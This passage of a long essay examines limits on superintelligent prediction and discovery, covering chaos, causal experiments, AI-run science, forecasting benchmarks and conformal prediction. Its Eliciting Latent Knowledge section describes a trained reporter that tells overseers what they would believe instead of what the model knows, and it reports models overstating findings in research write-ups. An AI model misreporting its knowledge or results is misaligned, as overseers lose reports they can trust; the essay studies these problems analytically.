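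Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the protein instead (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, 2025). They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, which is too small to hold it. The models still put ATP in the same pocket, and mostly did so even when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that left no room for it.

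Physical laws imply that such changes should matter a great deal, so these models had probably learned where ATP usually goes more than the physics that puts it there. All of them date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. As in the cyclone results, a model can apply what it has learned to a new case that closely resembles cases in its data, but it becomes unreliable when the data contains nothing similar.

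### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even a perfect simulator needs to know the present state of the system, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ (delta) grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is now the rate of growth and has nothing to do with the λ in the domain-shift bound. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size Δ, we can set δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solve for t:

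t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements then adds (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, to the forecast.

Real weather is even harder to predict than this, because errors in small gusts and eddies double within minutes or hours and then spread to larger scales. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that these errors might limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, no matter how precise the measurements are.

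In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against an idea of Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could therefore predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson reply that approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's distant future. More intelligence could improve the instruments and the equations, but the time over which prediction is possible would still grow only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements.

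Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from reducing the starting error to zero. An error the size of an atom has to double about 53 times to reach 1,000 kilometres. That would take 106 days at two days per doubling, and far less time if the error doubled as fast as errors in small eddies do. Some events are random from the start. As far as physicists know, nothing in a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, so no amount of intelligence could predict the moment.

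Other predictions fail because they take too much computation. An ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to exactly describe 300 interacting quantum particles with two possible states each. So people may know the laws exactly and still be unable to calculate what follows from them. Approximations often work, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems.

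### What stays predictable

These limits apply to details, and averages can be much easier to predict. Nobody can predict which atoms in a radioactive sample will decay during one half-life, but in a sample of 10²⁰ atoms the number left will be half, to within about one part in ten billion. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day in 2060, but they can estimate how much warmer its summers will be by then.

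Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple kinds of chaos and think a superintelligence could find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that in some systems the averages change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started. The long-run history of a society may well be like this, in which case even its general character could be impossible to forecast.

Readers made a different objection in the comments under *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the discussion site LessWrong. One pointed out that people find ways to cope with whatever weather comes, as well as forecasting it. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. Another reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A third noted that a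 chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes also makes it easy to steer with small pushes, although others replied that this works only while someone keeps watching and pushing.

I think the objection is correct about most practical goals. With a thermostat, you can predict the temperature of a living room next January without forecasting the weather. But this approach doesn't help with events that nobody can control. Even a superintelligence could give a coastal city only a probability that a hurricane will hit it in the first week of next September. The city can build a sea wall, but to decide how high, it needs to know how strong the worst storms can get.

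## Producing new data through experiments

In many fields, people can change something and see what happens. These experiments create new data and can answer questions that observation alone cannot answer. Nobody can make a hurricane, though, so a city that wants to know how strong its worst storm could be has to rely on records and simulators.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose biologists divide their recordings of two sperm whales into ten-minute periods. The first whale makes a certain coda (A) in half of the periods, and the second whale dives (B) in half. In 80 per cent of the periods, either both A and B happen or neither does. The coda might be a signal that causes the dive. The dive might cause the coda, if the first whale calls when its companion leaves. Or a shoal of squid might cause both.

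All three explanations can produce the same recordings, so the biologists couldn't tell them apart however long they listened. But they could toss a coin before each period and play the coda through an underwater loudspeaker if it lands heads. Playing it sets A to 1 regardless of what the whales were about to do.

| True explanation | A and B agree when people only watch | B happens when people set A to 1 | A happens when people set B to 1 |
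|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| B causes A | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Something else causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In 50 playbacks, the second whale would dive about 40 times if the coda causes dives and about 25 times if it doesn't. To find out whether the dive causes the coda or the squid cause both, the biologists would have to make a wild whale dive, which is much harder than playing a recording.

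*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) describes the same two cases in abstract form. A model in which A causes B and one in which B causes A fit the same observations but not the same interventions. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions.

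Observation alone can still reveal some causes. Rain and a lawn sprinkler both make grass wet. If rain and sprinkling occur independently but each tends to go with wet grass, then wet grass can't be their common cause, because then they would tend to occur together. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) explains that observations can distinguish two causal diagrams if they differ in which variables are linked or in where independent causes share an effect, as rain and sprinkling do. Otherwise, people have to intervene or make assumptions about the form of the relationships.

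Language models learn by reading, but much of what they read describes experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that a system can learn how to experiment from passive data, especially when the data includes explanations, and use that strategy once it can act. According to the paper, active training would probably still work better. So a model may know how to design a playback experiment, but it can't read the results if nobody has run it.

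### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A system that learns to act from records of other people's actions can also misinterpret its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model that watches the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

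Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize. The correct calculation distinguishes between seeing a choice and making one:

P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The word "do" marks an action the model took itself. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's own random choice is not.

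The mistake can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that plays machine 3 and loses should become less confident that machine 3 is the best, because a loss is only a third as likely if it is (25 per cent against 75). But if the imitator also treats its own choice of machine 3 as an expert's, that choice is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best (60 per cent against 10). Since 6 × 1/3 = 2, the loss leaves the imitator with double the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular other machine, is the best.

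In one simulation the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. When Ortega and colleagues treated the imitator's past plays as interventions, it mostly settled on machine 1 in all three sample runs.

A model can learn this distinction if an expert shows it what they would have done at each step. Learning it from recordings alone was still an unsolved problem in 2021. More recordings don't solve it, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them. The problem matters less when the situation reveals what the expert knew. Genewein and colleagues list such delusions among the known weaknesses of training on collected data, and say newer models have improved somewhat on all of these weaknesses.

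Scientific papers could mislead a model in a similar way. Scientists mostly try experiments they have some reason to think will work, and they don't write down all their reasons. A model might learn that experiments of a certain type usually succeed, then propose a new one and predict the same success rate without the reasons the scientists had for choosing theirs.

### Choosing an informative experiment

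Since experiments cost time and money, it helps to know in advance which one is likely to teach the most. A common measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which a result will reduce uncertainty. If one hypothesis has probability p and its only rival has probability 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For two equally likely hypotheses this is 1 bit. Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the second is. After either result, one hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

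If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the gain is 1 − H(0.6), or about 0.03 bits. A laboratory would have to repeat this weak test about 40 times and take the majority result to be right as often as it would be after one strong test. A laboratory that chooses strong tests can therefore learn as much as a much larger one that chooses weak tests.

The same measure applies to the whales. If the only possibilities are "the coda causes the dive" and "the dive causes the coda", and both are equally likely, a single playback would provide about 0.07 bits of information about which is true, while another ten minutes of listening would provide none.

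The calculation depends on what the experimenter already believes. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of the first hypothesis would expect only about 0.025 bits from the strong test and might not run it, even if the hypothesis is false. The measure also covers only hypotheses that someone has thought of. If the squid explanation isn't on the list, the formula gives no reason to look for squid. So a superintelligence would need good prior assumptions to choose its experiments as well as to interpret them.

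### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose making interaction with the world the main source of training data for AI. They argue that the knowledge AI can extract from human data is approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs can't be in that data because people haven't made them yet. An agent's own experience can keep getting more useful as the agent improves. For example, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker.

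Their proposal has four parts:

- **Streams of experience.** An agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity over many months and find out whether its earlier advice had worked.
- **Actions and observations in the world.** As well as exchanging text with people, an agent could run programs, read environmental sensors, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.
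- **Grounded rewards.** The score would come from what happens after an action. Today an expert often judges a proposed cake recipe by reading it. A grounded reward would come from somebody eating the cake and reporting how it tastes.
- **Planning from experience.** An agent would build a world model that predicts the results of its actions, plan with it and correct it whenever a prediction fails. It might also develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

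Grounded rewards matter most for predictions that experts can't judge, because a correct prediction is rewarded even if every expert considers it absurd. But outcomes can take a long time to appear, and a single measurement can fail to capture what people want. A health assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate might recommend a drug that slows the heart. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could choose which measurements count and adjust that choice through feedback.

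They illustrate the need for experience by imagining a model trained on human thought from the past. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits if its texts were 5,000 years old, or Newton's mechanics if they were 300 years old. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, testing them and changing their minds.

Whether an experiment can settle a question depends on the test, and the shape of the Earth is a good example. Around 240 BC, Eratosthenes compared the height of the noon Sun in two Egyptian cities roughly 800 kilometres apart. When the Sun was directly overhead in one, it was about 7.2 degrees from overhead in the other. This fits a round Earth with a circumference of 40,000 kilometres and a distant Sun, but it also fits a flat Earth with the Sun only about 6,300 kilometres up.

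A third city 1,600 kilometres from the first would hardly have helped, because the predicted angle there is 14.4 degrees for a round Earth and 14.2 for a flat one. At 5,000 kilometres the predictions are 45 and 38 degrees, a difference large enough to measure even with a crude instrument. A model trained only on texts by people who believed in a flat Earth could have reconciled the Egyptian measurement with that belief, but not a measurement made 5,000 kilometres away.

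People 5,000 years ago also had a lifetime of experience, with immediate consequences for their mistakes, and many of them still believed in spirits, so experience alone doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. They lacked instruments, mathematics and the habit of testing one explanation against another. A modern AI can learn much of this from human text, which is a reason to combine learning from text with learning from experience.

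### Two companies and the role of simulation

Silver and Sutton have since each founded or co-founded a company to pursue these ideas. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. The company is committed to reinforcement learning, and several of its leading researchers worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes world models, or internal simulations, as the core of Silver's plan for agents that keep adapting.

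Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student of his. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of Ineffable's investors, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason is the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Any model of it is therefore an approximation that the agent must keep updating. They want to build a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

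The companies' aims overlap. Both want agents that learn continually, and the paper Silver and Sutton wrote together recommends world models. The main question is how far an agent can get in a simulation before it needs to check its results against the world. In Go, it can learn entirely in simulation, because the simulation is the game itself. For a new drug, simulation might only help it choose which ten molecules to make first.

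The big world hypothesis is plausible, but continual updating helps only after the first observations arrive. An agent that keeps learning might adapt quickly to a new disease, for example, but be no better than anyone else at predicting the first outbreak.

### What experience costs

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from simulations, where the problem and reward are precisely defined, to open-ended real-world problems. They think today's more general systems can. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), two particle physicists explain why this could be difficult.

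Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad works at the Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. An AI could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but a mistake could send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer added that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, whereas even a harmless physical experiment takes time and money.

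AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A laboratory with 100 benches, each completing one experiment a day, would need about 134 years to run that many experiments. An AI that learns from physical experiments therefore has to learn far more from each one than AlphaGo Zero learned from a game.

Silver replied that people should use the method where mistakes are small, so that the system can learn from them how to avoid big ones. This is sensible, but it assumes that small mistakes resemble big ones. The weather model trained on nothing stronger than moderate cyclones made a large error on the strongest ones, and an agent that has made only small mistakes might be just as unprepared to avoid a big one.

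Some experiments are impossible, such as creating a society of superintelligent systems several times and comparing the results. Researchers can experiment with small groups of AI agents, but their findings will apply to such a society only if the same mechanisms operate in both.

### How well AI chooses experiments today

Current models can already choose experiments well when given a clear problem and a quick way to score results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model to a new task. To measure scientific judgement separately from programming skill, the model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for every test.

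Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip and take up to 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. So it was probably better than the experts at choosing experiments, but it is unclear by how much. The comparison was fairly strict, because it set the model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt.

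The multiplier of the leading models, which reflects how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, which many scientific questions don't have.

Models did much worse when they had to invent a new method. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked models to find a method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the technique. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their findings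 in their write-ups.

The test covers just one invention, and a model could fail on one by bad luck and do well on another. Still, it tests more directly than TasteVal whether AI can make discoveries that aren't in its training data. The same models might have looked very capable if the task had been only to improve an existing method.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents had to decide even how to measure success. The researchers gave them six days, thousands of dollars and the main questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The reviewers found some of the agents' early ideas impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped those ideas because of tests on poor or artificial data. When the agents' own reviews revealed problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something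 else. They also stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so their verdicts could have been somewhat harsh.

The agents may have treated weak tests as strong ones. A failure on poor data is only weak evidence against an idea, so a careful researcher would have repeated the test on better data before giving up.

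AI already appears to speed up research considerably when people work with it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check that figure. The finding is compatible with the failures above, since people at the company can still choose the questions and discard bad ideas.

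### From the computer to the laboratory

All of these tests took place on computers, where an experiment is a program and rarely goes wrong unnoticed. *Embodied Science* (2026) describes how AI could do the same in a physical laboratory. A system reads the instruments, decides what to try next, carries it out with laboratory equipment and uses the new measurements to revise its plan. The last step is important because a robot that follows a fixed list of instructions can produce a lot of data but doesn't respond to the results.

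Making food that people like is one practical use for such a loop. The oatmeal learner in the no-free-lunch example could only guess at the bowls it hadn't tried, and general-purpose AI models can't reliably predict how food will taste either, according to the computer scientist Anna Thomas in Food Ingredients First's *Open-source AI lab aims to close taste and texture gaps*. Thomas and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to improve two kinds of plant-based dairy product. In general, the method works like this:

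1. Make a few recipes and have people rate them.
2. Fit a statistical model that estimates the rating of every other possible recipe, along with how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Make a recipe with a high estimate or a very uncertain one, since the first may be good and the second will be informative.
4. Add the new rating to the data and repeat.

Within a week, ratings from a trained panel rose by 29 per cent for one product and 26 per cent for the other. Human experts worked alongside the algorithm, and Thomas reported no comparison to show how much they could have achieved alone. But the loop didn't require anyone to know beforehand which recipe would taste best, because the tasters supplied the missing data.

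Harder experiments need more than a rating. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a system in which measurements by robots and people changed which biological targets, tests and explanations researchers considered next. The paper also notes that an experiment may fail because of the theory, the instrument, the material or the analysis. Contamination or a badly calibrated sensor can change what a result means.

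Suppose a theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and an experiment to test it always fails if the theory is wrong but fails only through somebody's mistake if it is right. If people make mistakes in 30 per cent of experiments, a failure lowers the theory's probability to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23 per cent. If they make mistakes in 5 per cent, a failure lowers it to about 5 per cent. Careful technique therefore makes each result more informative, as does a better choice of experiment.

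Much of this technique isn't written down. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with scientists at 12 laboratories and field sites about using AI in hands-on work. The scientists used AI mostly at their desks, and they worried about AI errors in high-stakes experiments, cramped and awkward workspaces, and AI's lack of the practical knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. This is a different kind of gap in human-generated data, because people have the knowledge but have never put it into words. Robots might acquire it through practice, although they would have to make some of the same mistakes people made.

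### The embodied bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues use the term "embodied bottleneck" for the need to test new concepts against physical reality before relying on them. An AI might propose a new law of nature in seconds, but the speed of chemical reactions and of moving heavy objects limits how quickly it can be tested. If progress depends on such tests, the growth of machine intelligence could slow to the speed of empirical science.

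*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. It concludes that the main limits would then be choosing what to pursue, obtaining physical evidence, validating results and getting institutions to accept responsibility for decisions.

The possible speed-up is easy to calculate. If a share s of a project's time goes on physical experiments, and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole project becomes

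1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Take a ten-month project with four months of experiments, so that s is 0.4. If AI does the rest a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over four months, and the speed-up is about 2.5. Making the AI a million times faster would hardly change this.

Better choices of experiment can shorten the remaining four months. If an AI could learn the same things in half the experimental time, the project would take about two months. An AI could also run more experiments at once. Suppose it has to find the right setting of a machine among 1,000 possibilities, and each test takes a week and shows whether a setting is too high or too low. Testing one setting a week and halving the range each time takes ten weeks and ten tests. Running 31 tests a week takes two weeks and 62 tests, and running 999 tests at once takes one week. Laboratories can often save time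 this way if they can afford the equipment.

Adding more laboratories doesn't shorten every delay. Giving a drug to 30,000 people for one year doesn't show what it does to one person after thirty years. A superintelligence might find an early sign of later harm, such as a change in the blood, but it would need some long-term evidence to know that the sign is reliable. That evidence may already exist in medical records if the drug is similar to older ones, but it may not if the drug is an entirely new type.

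The bottleneck is therefore tighter for some questions than for others. In mathematics and much of computer science it hardly exists, and in chemistry many tests take hours. In the study of whales it could be severe. If sperm whales used a certain coda only around newborn calves, researchers would have few chances to study it in any one family, because a female usually has a calf only once every four to six years. Researchers could follow more families at once, but codas differ between clans, so some of those families might never make the sound.

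## Judging predictions that no expert can check

Some experiments take decades and others are impossible, so people will sometimes have to decide whether to rely on a prediction before they can find out if it was right. If no expert can judge the prediction either, they can only judge the system that made it. This is hard even when the system has the right answer, because its training may have taught it to report something else.

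### Why a system might not report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a camera films it. Part of the AI is a network that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of events. Suppose a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and then steals the diamond. The owner still sees a diamond on film, but the network may well need to represent both the photograph and the theft to predict the rest of the film correctly.

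The owner now trains a "reporter", a second network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the film would believe.

Suppose the owner labels 10,000 films and is fooled by 100 of them. A direct translator matches 9,900 labels and a human simulator matches all 10,000, so training favours the simulator. If the owner manages to remove the 100 bad labels, both match all the remaining labels, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it becomes. The two give different answers only when people are wrong, which is when the owner needs the reporter.

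A preference for simple reporters might help, but not if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, because translating them could then take a more complicated network than imitating a person would. Christiano and colleagues considered many such training methods and found a conceivable failure for each. But they wanted a method that works in the worst case, and ordinary training might produce honest reporters much of the time. Nobody has a good way to tell when it has. The models that overstated their findings in Epoch AI's research test show that a report can already be convincing but inaccurate.

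### When the answer key is wrong

Genewein and colleagues describe a broader evaluation problem. Developers improve a system by measuring it often and adjusting it, so they need scores that are quick to produce, cover general ability and remain meaningful above human level.

By 2026 human answers were barely good enough to grade AI on some problems in theoretical physics. Suvrat Raju and other physicists wrote 50 research problems whose answers had never appeared online, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored nearly 90 per cent. The team then gave the model the human solutions to see where it had gone wrong, and it identified subtle errors in them. After checking, the physicists raised its score to 49 out of 50. Training on the original answer key would have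 penalised the model for several correct answers.

The physicists could correct the answer key because checking a suspicious step in a derivation is much easier than finding the whole solution. A bare statement that a drug will be safe for thirty years has no steps to check. Raju doesn't plan to write a harder set because the contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and unsolved research questions have no answer key.

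Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could automate test writing, for example by having AI systems set each other problems, or measure progress towards an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. Discoveries are rare, however, so those scores would arrive slowly and be noisy.

### Scoring forecasts by what happens

For many questions about the world, people can wait and see. The usual score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

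(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives each of two events an 80 per cent chance and only one happens, the scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which average 0.34. A forecast of 50 per cent for both events would have scored 0.25.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and states probability q, the expected score is

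0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

If a system thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening, the squared error it expects from a forecast of q is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is 0.25 for q = 0.5, 0.30 for q = 1, and lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Training on outcomes therefore gives the system no reason to forecast what people would believe instead of what it expects to happen, at least if announcing the forecast doesn't affect the event.

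### AI forecasters against the best humans

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done best in forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. According to Epoch AI, scores are adjusted for difficulty and run from 0 to 100 per cent, and an uninformed guess scores 50.

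By July 2026 several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated a slightly later date for parity, November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

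The human scores date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the question sets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving machines with people's performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The Institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

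*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters on the main ForecastBench board see the market's price for each market question as it stood ten days before the deadline. Submitting that price unchanged would score 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system about 76.6, but of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, which is close to guessing, and 68.1 with it.

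Much of the AI's apparent foresight on these questions may come from the people who set the market prices, which the superforecasters also saw. A question that nobody has data on probably won't have an informed market whose prices the AI can use.

Live contests avoid some of these difficulties. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. A negative score means the professionals did better.

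| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which fits the earlier arithmetic showing that adding many weaker voters can make a good team worse.

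On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that the cup's questions cover only about the next four months. So the best AI systems and the best people are now roughly equal on questions that resolve within months.

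### Are people already near the limit?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Their reason, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, is that these events have a high "irreducible error" and the best human forecasters are already close to it.

Such an error certainly exists. If everything anyone could know leaves an event with a 30 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The dispute is over how much of the present human error is of this kind. On the 57 market questions from their 2024 round that have resolved, the superforecasters' average score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. AI could barely improve on these scores if a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.08, but it could halve the error if that figure is 0.04.

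The limit also depends on what a forecaster can find out. An election may look like a coin toss to someone who reads newspapers, but much less so to someone with good private polls. A superintelligence that could gather more evidence would face a lower limit than one that reads the same news as everyone else.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about chaos, with one side expecting it to stop machines and people at about the same point. The blog's author replied that six-day weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1990 even though six-month ones remain impossible, so a barrier can be real and still be far away. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best forecasters, now thinks they are close and notes that they keep improving dramatically with more computation. (He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting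 company.)

The Metaculus scores don't yet show whether AI forecasting has a ceiling near the human level. The bots' scores barely changed between spring and summer of 2026, which is consistent with a ceiling, but the change was also well within the noise. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. If the bots clearly outperform the professionals, Kapoor and Narayanan were wrong about forecasting, but a pause at the human level would be harder to interpret.

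### Why a good record may not carry over

Even a forecaster far better than any human at predicting elections could be unreliable about unfamiliar events, and its record might not show it. Suppose a system gives 1,000 events a 90 per cent chance and 900 of them happen, so that it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 990 of the events were familiar and 898 of those happened, then only 2 of the 10 unfamiliar events did, and 90 per cent was far too high for them.

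Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040. The forecasts are close, but all three forecasters could read much the same sources, so they could easily share a mistake.

The same two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1 and 2.2 per cent. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". That judgement may still be correct. But someone who decides which questions are out of distribution after seeing the forecasts can reject any they dislike, so they would need to decide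 beforehand.

#### Intervals with a guarantee, and what it needs

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, looks like a way around this, because it puts a guaranteed margin of error around the predictions of any model, however bad the model is. For a 90 per cent interval it works like this:

1. Take 99 cases that the model was not trained on and whose answers are known.
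2. Measure how far the model's prediction was from the truth in each, and sort the errors by size.
3. Find the 90th smallest error and call it q.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 90 per cent. This holds for any model, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

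Storms stronger than any in the training data break this condition. Suppose the weather model trained without strong cyclones had q = 8 hectopascals on ordinary storms. For Hurricane Lee, it never predicted a pressure below 980 hectopascals, so its intervals would never have extended below 972, but the storm's actual pressure fell below 970. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases, so it could hold even if the intervals missed every rare storm.

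*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) partly repaired the method by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new one. This requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of case has become, and it assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same answers. If no old case resembles the new one, the interval becomes infinitely wide, which is correct but doesn't help a doctor choose a drug.

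### Getting a strong model to exceed its teachers

If people can't label the hard cases correctly, perhaps a capable model can learn the right idea from their imperfect labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by letting a weak model play the part of the human. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, trained a much stronger model on those labels, and checked the result against the true answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

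(strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with true answers − weak model)

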